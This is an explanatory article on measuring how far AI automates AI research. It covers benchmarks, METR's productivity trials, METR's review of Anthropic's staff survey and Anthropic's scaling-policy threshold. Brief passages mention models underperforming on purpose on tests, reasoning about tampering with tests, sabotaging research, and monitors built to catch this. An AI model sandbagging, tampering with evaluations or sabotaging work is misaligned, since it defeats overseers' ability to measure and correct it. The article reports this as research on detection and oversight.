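A failed test can shift a company's estimate more than a passed one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could automate research. Its test would be passed by 95% of models with that ability, but also by 60% of models without it, because the tasks are short and tidy. The chance falls to about 3% if the model fails and rises only to about 28% if it passes.

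A low score is reassuring only if testers got the model to perform at its best. Anthropic's record of policy changes (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic thought this had probably not hidden much ability. A model might also do badly on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes work on automated monitors to catch this, and on whether models can reason about how to tamper with a test.

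Wijk was lead author of RE-Bench, a benchmark described here from other documents rather than from the paper that introduced it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) list it among tests of abilities directly relevant to AI R&D, most of which cover software engineering. They recommend reporting human results next to those of AI agents working alone, since a score means little without knowing what a skilled engineer would get. If testers know how long people took, they can also report the length of task that an agent completes 50% or 80% of the time.

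Even an agent that beat the experts on such a benchmark might be a poor researcher. Real research has vaguer goals, takes longer and requires coordination across projects. Choosing which idea to pursue is also a large part of the work, and existing benchmarks mostly leave it out. Chan and colleagues conclude that rising scores can show that automation is getting closer but "might not tell us how far away we are". Scores can also mislead if a model saw the answers in training, or if one tester gave it better tools than another did.

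The bigger difficulty in 2026 was that models had started to pass almost every test, and a test that every new model passes can no longer show that a model is below a capability threshold. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had reached this point by February, and METR's set of tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less, was close to it. Anthropic still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its AI R&D threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

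### Do better scores mean faster research?

One alternative is to measure directly whether AI makes people faster. METR did this between February and June 2025 in a randomised trial with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers described each task in advance, METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for it, and they recorded how long it took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

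The trial tested early-2025 tools on software projects that the developers already knew well, so it is weak evidence about AI research in late 2026. But it does show that capable models don't always save time, and that people can be wrong about whether the tools speed them up or slow them down.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part before, tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

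METR thinks these figures understate the real gain. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, though the lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably also put some off. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task. METR's conclusion that newer models speed developers up therefore rests more on interviews and reasoning about the missing tasks than on the measured times, and METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

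A trial of this kind gets harder to run as AI gets more useful, so researchers have turned to records of ordinary work. The research group Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce individual changes that engineers had made to OpenAI's public Codex repository. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced changes estimated to take more than 24 hours in total. That much work would be hard to do in a day without AI, but the estimates come from AI models, and a change that would take a person a long time isn't necessarily worth much.

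Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much a gain in code output raises research output (Kwa, 2026). Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. In a standard economic model, a researcher's output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

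The estimate hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than the model assumes. Researchers would have written far more than eight times as much code if it were both very quick to write and very valuable, and less if it were neither. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if the model allows for AI helping less with important code than with trivial code.

The eightfold increase is the weak point, because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is inflated by a factor in the middle of that range, the gain falls to about two. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa had seen colleagues redo all the statistics in a project for a single sanity check. He considered about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, but warned that others at METR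 disagreed.

Each of these measures has a serious flaw, so Chan and colleagues propose tracking 14 together. Five come from experiments, such as testing whether a company's monitoring catches an AI system told to sabotage research. Two come from staff surveys, and the other seven track how the company operates, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI-written work is defective, and which actions AI systems may take without approval.

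Several of these measure how automation affects oversight, which a benchmark can't show. If a company used AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-written work were rising, both together would be more worrying than either trend alone. Chan and colleagues also want companies to check whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. Because some of the data is commercially sensitive, they suggest reporting it confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

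### How good was Anthropic's survey?

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated R&D was very low. Most of its autonomy tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR published a review of that argument in May, without naming individual authors.

The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to METR, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, and that difference matters a great deal for a claim of very low risk.

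Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic was expected to correct this, so METR dropped the objection from an updated version of its review.

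METR also worried that the survey encouraged reassuring answers. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that the company would use it to rule the threshold in or out, and the table with the key question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Only employees with worrying answers got follow-up messages, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. An earlier METR trial had also given it reason to distrust people's judgements of how much AI helps them.

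METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, and accepted that this would hold if every developer had similar models and practices. But it wanted an argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields. METR's agreement also depended on evidence from outside the original report. It wrote that it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone.

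To fix these problems, METR suggested asking more people, wording the questions neutrally and offering an answer such as "<1% chance". It also recommended tracking signs that might appear earlier, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency and in spending on AI research.

### What did Wijk want from company policies?

In May 2024 Wijk said that a responsible scaling policy, also called a frontier safety policy, should set its red lines in advance and include commitments about whether to build a model at all. He also wanted changes to the policy to be open to public scrutiny and the evaluations behind it to be accountable. He thought many policies did poorly on accountability.

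Wijk wrote this almost two years before Anthropic adopted the current version of its policy, so the comparison below is not his verdict on it. Anthropic's policy is a good case to examine because the company has since announced that it reached its AI R&D threshold.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, handled the decision to build a model well. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company gave up that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

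Anthropic's reason is that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on advanced models. This could well be true, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen. But almost any leading company could use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them stops. Anthropic partly addresses this with commitments that apply when it is confident that its relevant competitors are taking the same precautions. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which is weaker than the commitment Wijk had asked for.

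The policy defines the red lines more precisely than it explains how to test for them. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a line, or which safeguards will then be needed. It instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, and concedes that they may disagree greatly about what makes an argument good.

The policy does better on public scrutiny. Anthropic publishes old versions and marked-up changes. In April, after readers pointed out an ambiguity in the AI R&D threshold, it clarified that "doubling" meant doubling the rate at which AI improves, not the productivity of researchers.

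Accountability is mixed, since METR's review found real faults but Anthropic could have stopped its publication. Since late April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report. METR did review that report's section on automated R&D, but not until November.

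### What happens when a company reaches the threshold?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, gives two ways to meet the AI R&D threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has two parts:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
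- It must be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. Suppose computing power triples in a normal year and better methods make it three times as effective, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two normal years would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company progressing at double the rate would achieve that in one year.

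Doubling the pace of research without extra chips would take about 3.5 times the labour. Kwa calculated this using a rule from Greenblatt, close to Cotra's square-root rule, that multiplies labour to the power of 0.55 by computing power to the power of 0.45. Kwa estimated that more than 90% of coding would have to be automated by then. On Kwa's reading, extra computing power doesn't count towards the threshold, so a company with eight times as many chips and researchers 3.5 times as productive would only just be reaching it, even though its research would go about five times faster.

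Once Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for misconduct by people or models. It will test its models systematically for bad behaviour, try to break its own safeguards, and pay for ambitious security research. It will also publish its findings and submit them to at least one outside reviewer. The list does not include a pause, and Anthropic warns that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

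The stricter measures appear only in its recommendations for the industry. Developers past the threshold should be able to make a strong case that even attackers backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing a model. This would probably require security near the fourth level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Developers should also be able to stop insiders, including the chief executive, from misusing a model.

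Greenblatt has criticised security requirements for coming too late. Strong security takes years to build, so a company that promised to have it at the AI R&D threshold would need to start well before then. Anthropic had launched its security research projects by April 2026, but they are exploratory and do not guarantee protection by a given date.

In early November Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that the company also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering policy changes to keep people in control.

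On 10 November, Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company bases the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". One day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on what it expects. An early warning should work this way, and this may be the only practical way to use this one, because the threshold of a twofold speed-up was near the middle of METR's range of estimates for Anthropic.
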